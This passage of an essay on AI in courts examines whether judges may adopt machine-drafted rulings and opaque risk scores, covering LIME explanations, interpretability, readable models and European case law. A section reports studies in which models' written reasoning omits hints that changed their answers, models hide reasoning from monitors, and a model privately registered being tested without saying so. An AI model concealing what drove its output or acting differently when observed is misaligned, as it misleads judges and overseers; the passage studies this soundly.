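On an opposing view, the constraint view, justification is part of deciding. Judges may not give an outcome they cannot justify in the form the law requires, so this requirement rules out some outcomes before they sign anything. It also shapes how they think, because a judge who will have to defend a refusal by citing statute and evidence has to look for both while deciding.

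This view is compatible with much of what the realists said. A judge who starts from a hunch and rationalises it still has to abandon the hunch if no acceptable rationalisation exists. Judges have to explain how they resolved the disputed points and why they rejected important evidence, but the view does not require them to record every mental step.

But the constraint alone does not refute Volokh. His machine judge would also satisfy it, since the machine would never choose an outcome without a persuasive ruling to support it. To exclude the machine, a defender of the constraint view has to add that whoever decides must also justify the decision, and must apply the same standards to both tasks. Volokh's machine fails that requirement because it chooses an outcome by a persuasion score and justifies it by the law.

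A judge who tests a machine draft can still give written reasons that produced the decision. This happens if the judge checks each ground against the file and the statute, looks for evidence on the other side, and signs only because the grounds hold up. The model generated the wording by predicting text, but the judge accepted it for legal reasons. Similarly, a barrister may write an argument for a fee and without believing it, but once the judge accepts it on its merits, it becomes the judge's own reason for the decision.

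So the constraint view permits a judge to adopt a machine draft, provided that he or she would have refused to sign if the grounds had failed. Machine drafting weakens the constraint in practice. A judge who struggles to justify refusing release learns that the grounds may be weak, but a language model can produce fluent reasons for refusing release, or for granting it, in a minute. If acceptable reasons are available for every outcome, requiring them rules out very little. The judge then has to test the draft to find the weak points that writing it would have exposed.

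### The park bench

The German court presidents reach a compatible conclusion about summaries. In their example of the assault at a park bench, the judge may use the summary even though nobody can see how the model interpreted the word *Bank*. They argue that an opaque tool need not make the decision opaque, or reduce the judge's written reasons to a reconstruction of how he or she decided, because that depends on how the court uses the tool.

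The distinction between the two kinds of reasons helps explain why they are right about this case. The judge's ground is that the assault happened at a bench, and the witness statements are the evidence for it. How the model resolved the ambiguity is part of how a piece of information reached the judge, like the eyesight of a clerk who reads a file aloud. It is neither an operative nor a justifying reason.

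But this example is easy because it depends on a single word, the file contains the answer, and a judge would probably notice if the summary confused a branch of a savings bank with a branch of a tree. The file contains nothing that the judge could compare with the 62%. If that figure makes the difference to the outcome, it is itself an operative reason, and the judge cannot replace it with a witness statement.

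The presidents have made a similar distinction. Their 2022 resolution, *Beschluss der 74. Jahrestagung*, called for stricter standards of traceability for software that proposes decisions to judges. It also criticised using AI to standardise sentencing, forecasts of reoffending or the assessment of evidence, because one-sided programming could make the results discriminatory. The release case involves both a proposed decision and a forecast of reoffending, so the park bench example cannot settle it.

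Isabelle Biallaß, a judge at the Higher Regional Court in Hamm who worked on the presidents' 2026 paper, puts more weight on the model itself. Her *Stellungnahme*, a statement to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, stresses that a judge cannot follow a language model's decision structure. The presidents agree, but they focus on how the court uses the technology. Their focus seems more helpful for a summary that the judge can check, because it distinguishes the summary from a risk score, while the model's opacity does not.

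Their 2026 paper also makes practical demands that fit this approach. They want courts to use language models as little as possible where a program with fixed rules would do, and they want tools to display intermediate steps and link directly to their sources. A link from the draft to page 640 would let the judge read the favourable report and rely on it instead of on the summary's mention of it.

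### Three ways to the same refusal

If three judges each signed the same refusal in the release case, word for word, nobody could tell from the text which judge had signed a given copy.

One judge reads the file, decides to refuse because of the assault and the unfinished programme, and then tells the language model to draft a ruling on those grounds. Several judges who have spoken publicly about drafting with AI work in this order. Volokh describes staff attorneys who draft from a judge's outline in the same way. He also suggests that a dissatisfied judge could ask an AI system for a ruling with the opposite result.

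On the output view, the draft is acceptable if it is persuasive. On the constraint view, it is also acceptable, as long as the judge reads it critically and reconsiders the decision if the argument looks weak on paper. But the model may add a reason the judge never considered. In this version, it found the housing problem in the file and supplied it as a third reason. The problem is real and relevant, so it helps to justify the refusal, but the prisoner may now spend months looking for a flat that would have made no difference to the decision. The judge should either delete the added reason or consider whether it really counts against release.

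The written reasons can also be incomplete. If this judge saw the 62% before deciding and it changed the outcome, the ruling omits a reason that helped produce the decision, even though the judge made that decision before a machine wrote any of the text.

**Another judge reads the draft first and agrees with it.** On the output view, this changes nothing, because the text is the same. On the constraint view, the answer depends on what the judge did before agreeing. A judge who then reads the file, finds the psychiatrist's report and concludes that the assault outweighs it has tested the refusal, and the ruling should now include that conclusion. A judge who merely finds the draft convincing may sincerely hold its reasons but has not tested them.

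The German presidents would also let a judge adopt the draft after an independent check. They want courts to tell judges to discard any AI recommendation they doubt.

As a check, the judge could adapt Volokh's method of comparing rulings and ask for a second draft, based on the same file, that grants release. If it seems just as convincing, the reasons in the first draft did not settle the matter, and the judge may have been persuaded by that draft because it came first. The second draft may also cite page 640 and so reveal what the first left out. This check takes little effort, although a model that overlooked the report once may do so again.

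The third judge signs the ruling without reading it, so its reasons cannot have influenced this judge. On the constraint view, the judge has not really decided the case, because no weakness in the reasons could have prevented the signature. The German presidents would also reject signing unread, since they require judges to form their own conviction.

The output view doesn't easily explain what is wrong here. Its defenders can object that some unread drafts will be bad, and that a judge who reads them will catch some of the errors. That objection weakens as the models improve, and it disappears if a model makes fewer mistakes than the judges who check it. Anyone who would still object to the third judge must care about something besides the text.

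Volokh himself does not defend signing a decision without reading it. He would let an AI system decide cases only after it had passed the tests, and he expects this would require changes to the federal and state constitutions. The parties would then know that a machine was deciding. The third judge has not tested the system and lets the prisoner believe that a judge considered the case.

### The comparison with law clerks

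Judges have long signed rulings that somebody else drafted, including some drafted before the judge had decided. American staff attorneys often write memos for judges to see before reading the parties' briefs, and these sometimes recommend a result. In the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, staff attorneys present draft decisions in simple cases to a panel of judges. Magistrate judges, who assist federal district judges, write reports that recommend a result. Courts therefore already accept that a judge may read a draft before deciding when a person wrote it, and Volokh sees no reason to treat an AI system differently if it does the work as well as a person does.

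The comparison between a clerk and a language model works for the text of a draft. An accurate and legally sound paragraph about the assault is no worse if a language model wrote it instead of a clerk. The comparison fails in some other respects.

A judge can ask a clerk why the draft omits the psychiatrist's report. The clerk might say that the report was three years old, or admit to having skipped that part of the file. Clerks can misremember or make excuses, but the judge can question them about what they read and did. A language model will answer the same question fluently, but its answer may not describe how it produced the draft.

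A good clerk also notices things that nobody asked about. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, Schlegel, a judge, describes giving a legal AI tool a new case and detailed instructions. The tool had to verify the parties' authorities, research the law, summarise the record, build a timeline and only then write a neutral memo without recommending a result. Schlegel found the memo careful and useful, with no obvious hallucinations. The law clerk then pointed out, correctly, that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

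This is one judge's anecdote about one tool, which had strict instructions to stay within its task. Schlegel acknowledges that an extra instruction to check for mootness might have caught the problem. But a judge can only write instructions for problems he or she has thought of. In the release case, a clerk might notice that the sentence ends in two weeks anyway, while the model goes on weighing the assault against the treatment programme.

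Another difference between the magistrate judge's report and a private machine draft is that the parties receive the report and can object to it before the district judge decides. The prisoner in the release case sees only the signed ruling and cannot point out that the first draft left out page 640. A court could narrow this gap by giving the parties the draft, but every draft would then become something to litigate.

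Finally, a judge who works with a clerk every day learns which mistakes that clerk tends to make, and Volokh notes that judges may supervise recent graduates especially closely because these clerks lack experience. But a judge may not know how a clerk produced a draft, and some clerks now use AI.

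## What opacity hides from the judge and what explanations recover

Opacity in a learning system has several causes, and courts can remove some of them. But the fourth step of the argument about judicial independence depends on the assumption that nobody can examine the grounds for the system's output.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three causes of opacity. A company or state may deliberately keep a system secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the scale of machine learning and the way it works may prevent people from understanding it. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, divides the problem in much the same way and asks what the law can do about it.

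A court can respond to **secrecy** by ordering disclosure. The American risk tool COMPAS, for example, calculates its score for violent reoffending with an equation that weighs a person's history of violence and non-compliance against age, age at first arrest and education. A judge who knew the secret weights could check the score with a calculator. A court can also refuse the output if the developer will not disclose the formula. Chesterman cites a Californian appeal court that did so in 2017, partly because the developer of forensic software would not share its formula with other scientists.

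Where the obstacle is a **lack of technical knowledge**, the court can appoint an expert, as it would for a set of company accounts.

**Scale** is harder to deal with. The German court presidents give the example of a neural network, a learning system made of many connected numbers, that recognises pictures of cats. A person can inspect every number in it and still not learn whether it identifies a cat by the tail, the shape of the ears or some combination of the two. In the release case, a court order might produce hundreds of millions of numbers. An expert could explain each multiplication and still be unable to say why this prisoner scored 62%. Chesterman concludes that such systems may need new forms of explanation, and that otherwise people must either accept that some machine decisions have no explanation or keep machines out of those decisions.

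Some learning systems are more opaque than others. Brodowski (2024), in *Datengestützte Prognose justizieller Entscheidungen*, notes that people can follow the criteria in a rule-based program, but can follow those in a neural network less well or not at all. Other kinds of machine learning fall in between, such as the random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees and makes it easier to see how much each factor counts.

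The size of a large network prevents the judge from tracing how it produced a score, but the judge may still be able to test the score. An employer who rejects a woman is unlikely to admit to bias and may not be aware of any, but, as Chesterman points out, an auditor can rerun a hiring program with altered details and compare the results. The auditor needs access to the working system to do this, so a company can block the test by refusing access, even if the court would have learned nothing from its code.

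### A local explanation of the 62%

Some explanation methods consist of many such tests. One of the best known is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME runs the system repeatedly and doesn't need access to its inner workings. It looks for a simple description that works for cases close to the one at hand, rather than for the whole system, much as a straight line can match a short stretch of a curve.

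Suppose that the prisoner's record includes a failed drug test, an assault in prison and a home address in a heavily policed district. With invented numbers, LIME would work like this:

1. It makes altered copies of the record by removing one or more of these entries.
2. It runs the risk system on each copy and notes the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real record. In this example, the weight halves with every entry removed.
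4. It fits a simple model to the scores, in which each entry adds a fixed number of points. Copies with larger weights count for more.

| Version of the record | System's score | Weight | Simple model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three entries | 62% | 1 | 61% |
| Without the drug test | 50% | 1/2 | 51% |
| Without the assault | 46% | 1/2 | 47% |
| Without the district | 54% | 1/2 | 55% |
| Without all three | 35% | 1/8 | 31% |

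The simple model starts at 31 points and adds 10 for the drug test, 14 for the assault and 6 for the district. The judge would see those three numbers as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the explanation ξ(x) as follows:

ξ(x) = the model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here x is the prisoner's record, f is the risk system and g is a candidate simple model. Each z is one version of the record, z′ lists the entries it contains, and π(z) is its weight. L measures how badly the simple model matches the system near this case. In the table, the simple model is off by 1 point in the first four rows and by 4 in the last, so L is 1 × 1 + 3 × ½ × 1 + ⅛ × 16 = 4.5. No other choice of starting value and points gives a smaller total. The term Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit the number of entries.

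A real record has many more entries, so LIME makes far more copies and removes entries from each at random. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

### What the judge learns from it

If the laboratory later withdrew the failed drug test, the judge could now find out how much it had affected the score. LIME attributes about 10 points to the test. The row without the test shows the effect more directly, with the score falling from 62% to 50%. For a single disputed entry, running the system again is simpler and more exact than any fitted explanation, and a court could reasonably expect a supplier to make this possible.

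LIME is more useful when nobody yet knows which entry to dispute. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right for 94% of posts that were not in its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of the collection that could not be detected from its accuracy figure.

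Still, the explanation leaves a lot out. In the release case, half of the 62 points come from the starting value of 31, which reflects the rest of the record and whatever the system assumes about prisoners in general. The simple model may also fit badly. With all three entries removed, its estimate is 4 points too low, because the system does more than add the entries together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple explanation if the system behaves irregularly even in cases similar to the one being explained. They suggest estimating the fit and showing it to the user, and a judge should ask for that estimate.

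The result also depends on which copies the method randomly makes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this random sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME. If one run gives the drug test 10 points and the next gives it 4, the judge has learned little about how much the drug test counted. Running the method a few times would reveal the problem.

The explanation describes only the system's behaviour. The judge cannot learn from it that the laboratory withdrew the test, or whether prisoners who commit an assault really are 14 points more likely to reoffend.

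The explanation also cannot establish whether a factor is a lawful ground. The 6 points for the district show that the address raised the score. The statute and the constitution determine whether a judge may keep someone in prison partly because of where they lived, regardless of whether the district improves the predictions. The explanation is valuable because it gives the prisoner's lawyer something to object to, but the judge still has to rule on the objection.

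Removing an unlawful factor can be difficult too. In *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony*, Muhlenbach, Nguyen Phuoc and Sayn (2020) trained a random forest on French divorce decisions to predict whether the court would grant alimony (financial support for a former spouse). When they ranked the factors by how much the model used them, the location of the court came first with a value of 107.1, compared with 33.7 for the lump sum requested. This surprised them, because the law is the same throughout France. When they left the location out, the model still predicted the result correctly in 99.89% of cases.

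There are three reasons to be cautious about that fix. This type of ranking tends to favour factors with many possible values, and the data covered dozens of courts. In more than half of the usable cases, the spouses had already agreed and the judge almost always approved, so the high accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model predicts disputed cases. Finally, a model can often reconstruct a deleted factor from others. If a developer deletes the prisoner's district, the system may rely on the prisoner's school or number of police stops instead. An explanation would then list the school, and the judge might not realise that it stood in for the district.

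The German court presidents describe explanations of this kind as plausible reconstructions, fundamentally different from seeing the actual internal process. They are right, but the difference matters less for some purposes than for others. To find out whether a withdrawn drug test affected the score, the judge needs a reliable comparison of the scores with and without the test, but does not need a record of the calculation.

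### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can explain itself in words. Before they answer, many newer models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. If it were faithful, a judge could read it like a clerk's notes.

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning gives the hint as a reason.

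Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 whether two models' chains of thought mentioned hints that had changed the models' answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mentioned them only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so judges should not take a long and careful explanation as a sign that it is faithful.

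Young repeated the test with twelve models that anyone can download, using 498 questions on general and scientific subjects. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the best model acknowledged the hint 89.9% of the time and the worst 39.7%. The models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user, but only 35.5% of those that relied on consistency with an earlier answer.

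Young also searched the texts for words that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. This may be the most important result for a court, because judges normally see the final answer. Suppose the prison governor in the release case had attached a note recommending refusal. The model's chain of thought could mention that recommendation while the draft ruling discusses only the assault and the treatment programme. Judges should read the chain of thought when they can, but suppliers do not always allow this. The German court presidents mention an OpenAI model that describes its steps to the user but keeps most of its chain of thought hidden.

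These percentages are approximate. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions also differ greatly from a 900-page file, in which many things may influence a draft and nobody knows in advance which to look for.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the test itself, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention a hint while checking its answer at the end, even though the hint played no part in the reasoning, so searching for mentions of the hint can mislead in both directions. The criticism is fair, because the governor's note might lead the model to look more closely at the assault, and the assault might then really support the refusal. But the prisoner would still want to know about the note, because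 if the governor had recommended release, the model might have found equally good grounds for it.

The judge can find out by deleting the note and asking for a new draft, or several if the model's answers vary. This is the same kind of check as removing the failed drug test from the record. It does not require the model's explanation of its own reasoning to be correct.

### Looking inside the network

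Researchers in a field called interpretability study a model's internal numbers to work out what it is doing. If they succeeded completely, opacity of scale would disappear.

Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about understanding neural networks fully. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed for a full understanding of the networks' mechanisms and now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

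One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra gives a monitor less information than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge who relies on written reasoning may therefore have less to read as models improve.

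One promising approach translates a model's internal numbers into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a language model. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together until the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original, which forces useful information into the description. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Other methods supported this finding.

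An expert using a tool like this might discover that the governor's note was represented inside the model when it drafted the refusal. But the training rewards descriptions for letting the second copy rebuild the snapshot, not directly for being true. Lindsey thinks such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaving models. They would need stronger support before a court could treat their descriptions as evidence.

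Some researchers are more optimistic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated from a preliminary audit that roughly 90% of the units he counted in one large language model have a single main function. Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, considers the result important but does not think it means researchers will soon solve interpretability. Even knowing each unit's function would not give the judge the grounds for a draft, because the draft depends on how vast numbers of units interact.

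### Models that a judge can read in full

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A simple explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it, but one that does not always match is sometimes wrong, and the user may not know when. In the worked example, the simple model is 1 point off for the real record and 4 points off for the record without the three entries.

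Rudin's best-known example is a set of three rules that predicts who will be arrested again within two years. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On records from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

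A judge can learn everything about this model in a minute, including its flaws. It treats young men differently from young women, which may be unlawful. The judge can also see that it leaves out the assault in prison, the treatment programme and the psychiatrist's report, which therefore still need separate consideration. With an opaque score, the judge might wrongly assume that the score reflected the psychiatrist's report, or might count the assault twice without knowing it was already included.

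The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. The evidence is mixed. Chesterman cites studies in which machine learning predicted reoffending better than traditional statistics did but was less transparent. In Broward County, the simple rules lost little or no accuracy. Simple models probably do best when the data consist of a few recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions. A short list of rules could not replace a language model for a 900-page file of reports and letters.

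Outperforming judges does not by itself justify using an opaque model either. The New York study of pretrial release estimated that a learning system could cut the number of people in jail without more crime, but its headline figures compare the system with judges. A model that people can read might achieve some of that gain too. A court considering an opaque risk score should therefore ask for a comparison with a readable model on the same prisoners. If the opaque model is right about one more prisoner in a hundred, the court has to decide whether this is worth losing the ability to check the grounds in all hundred cases.

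High accuracy can also be misleading. According to Brodowski, a program that predicted failure for every constitutional complaint in Germany would be right about 97% of the time. Its reasoning would be easy to follow, but it would be useless to a judge who has to find the 3% that succeed. Brodowski concludes more broadly that a correct prediction shows a correlation with the result but does not show whether the reasons for that result were sound.

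### Experts and instruments

Since courts already rely on experts and devices that judges do not understand, it may seem inconsistent to object to a risk score.

Chesterman notes that medicine also accepts a good deal of opacity. Regulators approve drugs that work in clinical trials even when it is unclear how they work. Juries are opaque too, since they give no reasons for their verdicts.

Opacity alone cannot disqualify a source. But courts and regulators control opaque sources in other ways, not all of which work for a learning system. A judge instructs the jury, for example, and can often set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached. A patient can ask about a drug's risks and refuse to take it, whereas a prisoner can't refuse to be scored by a learning system.

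The main safeguard with an expert is questioning. A psychiatrist can realise in the middle of an answer that the withdrawn drug test was important, and revise the opinion. But psychiatrists may be wrong about what influenced them, and they cannot forget a drug test they have seen. A learning system has an advantage here, because the court can remove the drug test and run the system again with everything else unchanged. However, the court learns only about the factors somebody thinks to test, and the system's output won't reveal unprompted that the laboratory has a poor reputation.

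A judge can trust a measuring device without understanding its sensor because somebody has checked the device against known values. For example, a technician can feed air with a known amount of alcohol into a breath tester, see whether the reading matches, and repeat this as often as necessary.

Nobody can check a risk score in this way. There is no known correct value for one prisoner, because he or she will either reoffend or not, and either result is compatible with a risk of 62%. Testers have to wait years and then compare large groups. They also learn mainly about prisoners whom judges released, because the others had no chance to reoffend outside. This makes the test weakest for the prisoners judges considered most dangerous. Even a well-tested system can be badly wrong about a prisoner whose record contains an unusual error. Chesterman adds that law, unlike medicine, generally requires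 an assessment of the individual case, not just a forecast based on many others.

The people affected must also be able to challenge a source that the judge cannot assess alone. The European Court of Human Rights considered this in *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997). A young woman had died in hospital after repeated operations, and her parents, who blamed the anaesthetic halothane, sued the hospital. The administrative court appointed a medical expert, who interviewed hospital staff, including the surgeon and the anaesthetist, without giving the parents a chance to attend. The expert also relied on documents the parents had not seen.

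The Strasbourg judges found that the parents had not had a fair hearing, even though they could criticise the expert's report once it was finished. The expert had to answer practically the same question as the court, in a technical field its judges did not know, so the report was likely to have a dominant influence on the court's view of the facts. The parents could have commented effectively only while the expert was still preparing the report, for example by questioning the witnesses.

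The Strasbourg court did not object to the French judges' lack of medical knowledge, which supports the view that judges may rely on sources they do not understand. But the less a judge can assess a source, the more important it is that the parties can test it. If the judge in the release case has no independent view of how likely the prisoner is to reoffend, the 62% may dominate the decision much as the medical report did. By analogy with *Mantovanelli*, the prisoner should then be able not only to comment on the number but also to see which entries the system used, correct them before it calculates the score, and ask for the system to be run again without a disputed entry.

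The analogy has limits. The case concerned a court-appointed expert, and the Strasbourg judges looked at the proceedings as a whole, so a score that plays a small part beside other evidence would raise less concern. The same approach would also be hard to apply to a private machine summary, which the judge may use without telling anyone.

### How much transparency a prediction needs

If complete transparency is impossible but some is necessary, a court needs to know how much is enough. A project at the University of Münster is studying this question for predictions in German criminal law. The researchers are concerned that judges may lose their monopoly on decisions if the results are largely shaped by AI recommendations that are hard to understand. They want to determine how transparent a recommendation must be, under the constitution and the law of criminal procedure, for the judge's decision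 to remain autonomous.

The discussion concerns three provisions of the German Criminal Code, which cover suspended sentences, early release from a fixed prison term and release from a life sentence. The release case would fall under the second. All three require the judge to consider the future, so a judge who rejects the software must still make a prediction. An experienced judge's impression of the prisoner is also a prediction, and usually nobody has measured how often such impressions are right.

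The Münster researchers are also considering whether a judge could justify relying on a partly opaque recommendation, perhaps by citing the system's record. For example, a judge could explain that independent testers had followed similar prisoners for three years and found the scores accurate. The judge could add that tests had found no sign of the system using a forbidden factor, and that removing the disputed drug test still left a risk of 50%.

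A judge who reasons this way treats the score as evidence about a group the prisoner belongs to. The judge would still have to explain why this prisoner resembles that group, and why a 50% risk is too high for release. If the psychiatrist's report on page 640 describes a change the system could not take into account, the judge might accept that the score is accurate for the group and still release the prisoner.

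## When an unforeseeable output takes control away

A system is opaque if the judge can't tell why it gave an output, and unforeseeable if the judge can't tell in advance what output it will give. A system can be one without the other. Anyone can understand a program that assigns cases by drawing random numbers, but nobody knows which judge will get the next case. A risk predictor that has stopped learning may be opaque, but a judge who runs it on a file today knows what score it will give the same file tomorrow.

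People who say that nobody can foresee what a learning system will do may mean any of four things:

- **The output is unknown until the system runs.** The judge in the release case did not know that the score would be 62%.
- **The system changes between cases.** An update in June may give a prisoner a different score from the one the same file would have received in May.
- **The same input produces different outputs.** The language model drafts a refusal, but might have drafted a release if the judge had pressed the button again.
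- **The system fails in unusual cases without warning.** It handles a thousand ordinary files well and then misreads a strange one, with the same confidence.

### Answers that nobody knows in advance

A judge can't foresee what a witness will say either. If the prisoner's former employer unexpectedly testifies that the prisoner threatened a colleague, the judge is still in control, because the judge can question the employer and decide how much to believe. Courts hear evidence because they don't know the answers beforehand. An output that is merely unknown until the system runs therefore doesn't take away the judge's legal power, influence over the outcome, or grasp of the grounds.

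Whether an unforeseeable output takes control away from the judge depends on whether the judge can assess it. Chesterman gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Lee later said that in their first game it made a move no human would have played, and only afterwards did it become clear that the move had prepared the win. A human supervisor with the power to veto AlphaGo's moves could not have told at the time whether this one was brilliant or a mistake. A judge can check an unexpected statement in a summary against the case file. An unexpectedly high risk score is more like AlphaGo's move, because the judge may be unable to tell whether it is right.

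### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which describes how the machine will behave. An operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine does not behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible.

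A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody in the building gave a command that caused it. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for behaviour they could neither predict nor prevent, but that society cannot realistically give up such machines. This leaves a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

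One reply is that people who choose to use an unpredictable machine can be responsible for that choice, even if they could not foresee the particular accident. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling unpredictable lifts without warning of the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer kind to choose. A judge nearly always has the safer option of deciding the case from the file.

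Many machines are also statistically predictable. Matthias rejects this reply because a figure such as "97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance" does not guarantee that a given lift will make no mistakes. But this standard seems too strict. Surgeons cannot guarantee the result of an operation, but they are still responsible for deciding to operate when they know the risk.

Another reply is that blame is only one kind of responsibility. A judge who relied on a skilfully forged document may be blameless, but still has to explain the ruling, and an appeal court still has to correct it. Someone kept in prison because of a faulty score has the same claim to an explanation and a correction, even if no one is to blame.

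One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. In a footnote, Matthias sets aside the "trivial solution" of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because nobody would need the machine if such an expert were available. This is the reply that matters most for courts, because in a courtroom the expert is available. A judge who could have checked the draft against the file, but signed it without doing so, had enough control to be responsible for the mistake, so the responsibility gap does not apply.

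The footnote still contains a warning for courts, since a judge who verifies everything saves little time. Matthias also points out that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, or because the machine has more information than its operator. A judge with three hours for a 900-page file is close to the first case, and a judge looking at an unexplained 62% is close to the second. Even then, nobody forces the judge to give the number any weight. It seems right to hold the judge responsible for relying on a score without knowing how reliable it was, but not for a specific error that no check could have revealed. If the court's IT department replaced the system overnight without telling the judges, the people who replaced it would be responsible for the consequences.

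### Systems that change between cases

Matthias's argument is strongest for systems that learn while in use, especially by trial and error. The lift has to try bad ways of distributing its cars to find better ones, so its mistakes are part of how it works. A release system that learned like this would have to experiment on prisoners, for example by recommending release for some people it had rated dangerous to find out what they would do, and no court could justify that. A system can also change in a less alarming way, by updating its estimates as new records arrive.

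Either way, the judge loses the evidence for trusting the system, because earlier tests and the judge's own experience with it no longer apply. Suppose the judge has noticed that the risk predictor underestimates how much treatment programmes reduce risk, and has been correcting for this. If an update removes the flaw, the judge's correction will make the result worse. The judge still has the legal power to decide, but is relying on outdated knowledge of the system without anyone noticing.

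Two of Europe's highest courts have considered such systems. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted a directive that requires airlines to hand over passenger data. National units compare the data with police databases and with "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must then review each match individually. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the national law that implemented the directive.

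The court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and the weight of each. The court also said that such technology could make the official's review of each match redundant, and that because it is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why the program had picked out a certain passenger. That passenger could then lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

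It is unclear how much this forbids. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, describes it as a ban on systems that can modify their criteria without human involvement. On that reading, the units could use a frozen neural network, or one that people retrain and check before each update. But the court's point about opacity applies equally to a frozen network.

The ban does not bind judges who use a risk score, because it rests on a single word in a law about air travel, but the reasons for it apply to them more readily. A judge who receives a score is in much the same position as the official who reviews a match, and the review is equally pointless if the judge can't find out what to look for. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a court that reviews the authorities' decision must also have had a chance to examine the criteria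 and "the operation of the programs applying those criteria". An appeal court reviewing a refusal of release has a similar need, but if the system has changed since the refusal, there may be nothing left to examine.

The German case concerned two states' laws on searching police data by computer. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court announced that the laws were unconstitutional. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir. *Artificial intelligence in court*, published by bidt, explains that the software was not AI, but the law was broad enough to permit AI, so the judges set standards for that too.

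In its judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) warned that self-learning systems can refine the profiles that police officers use, or create new ones, and "increasingly detach themselves from the human programming that created them". People may then be unable to check the results, and the state may lose oversight of the technology. The police may therefore use such systems only with "special procedural safeguards". If a legislature wants to let the police analyse data before there is any identifiable danger, the law must explicitly rule out self-learning systems.

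The two courts use the term "self-learning systems" differently. The EU court described systems that modify themselves, whereas the German court treated the term as another name for AI, which seems to include frozen systems. The German court also observed that programs with fixed rules can be too complex for users or the people affected to scrutinise. Freezing a system would therefore not be enough to satisfy the German court.

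This judgment does not apply directly to a release hearing either. It protects people's control over their personal data against secret police measures, which they usually never discover and so cannot challenge, whereas a prisoner knows about the hearing and can appeal. But the German court made the safeguards depend on how seriously the measure affects people, and few measures are more serious than keeping someone in prison. The court also suggested that the state may have to monitor how complex software performs over time. That would make sense for a risk score, because its accuracy can decline as the prison population changes, even if the system stays the same.

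### Different answers to the same question

Virginia's Supreme Court removed Judge James Shull from office after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares his coin toss to language models' answers in hard cases, which it found also depend partly on chance.

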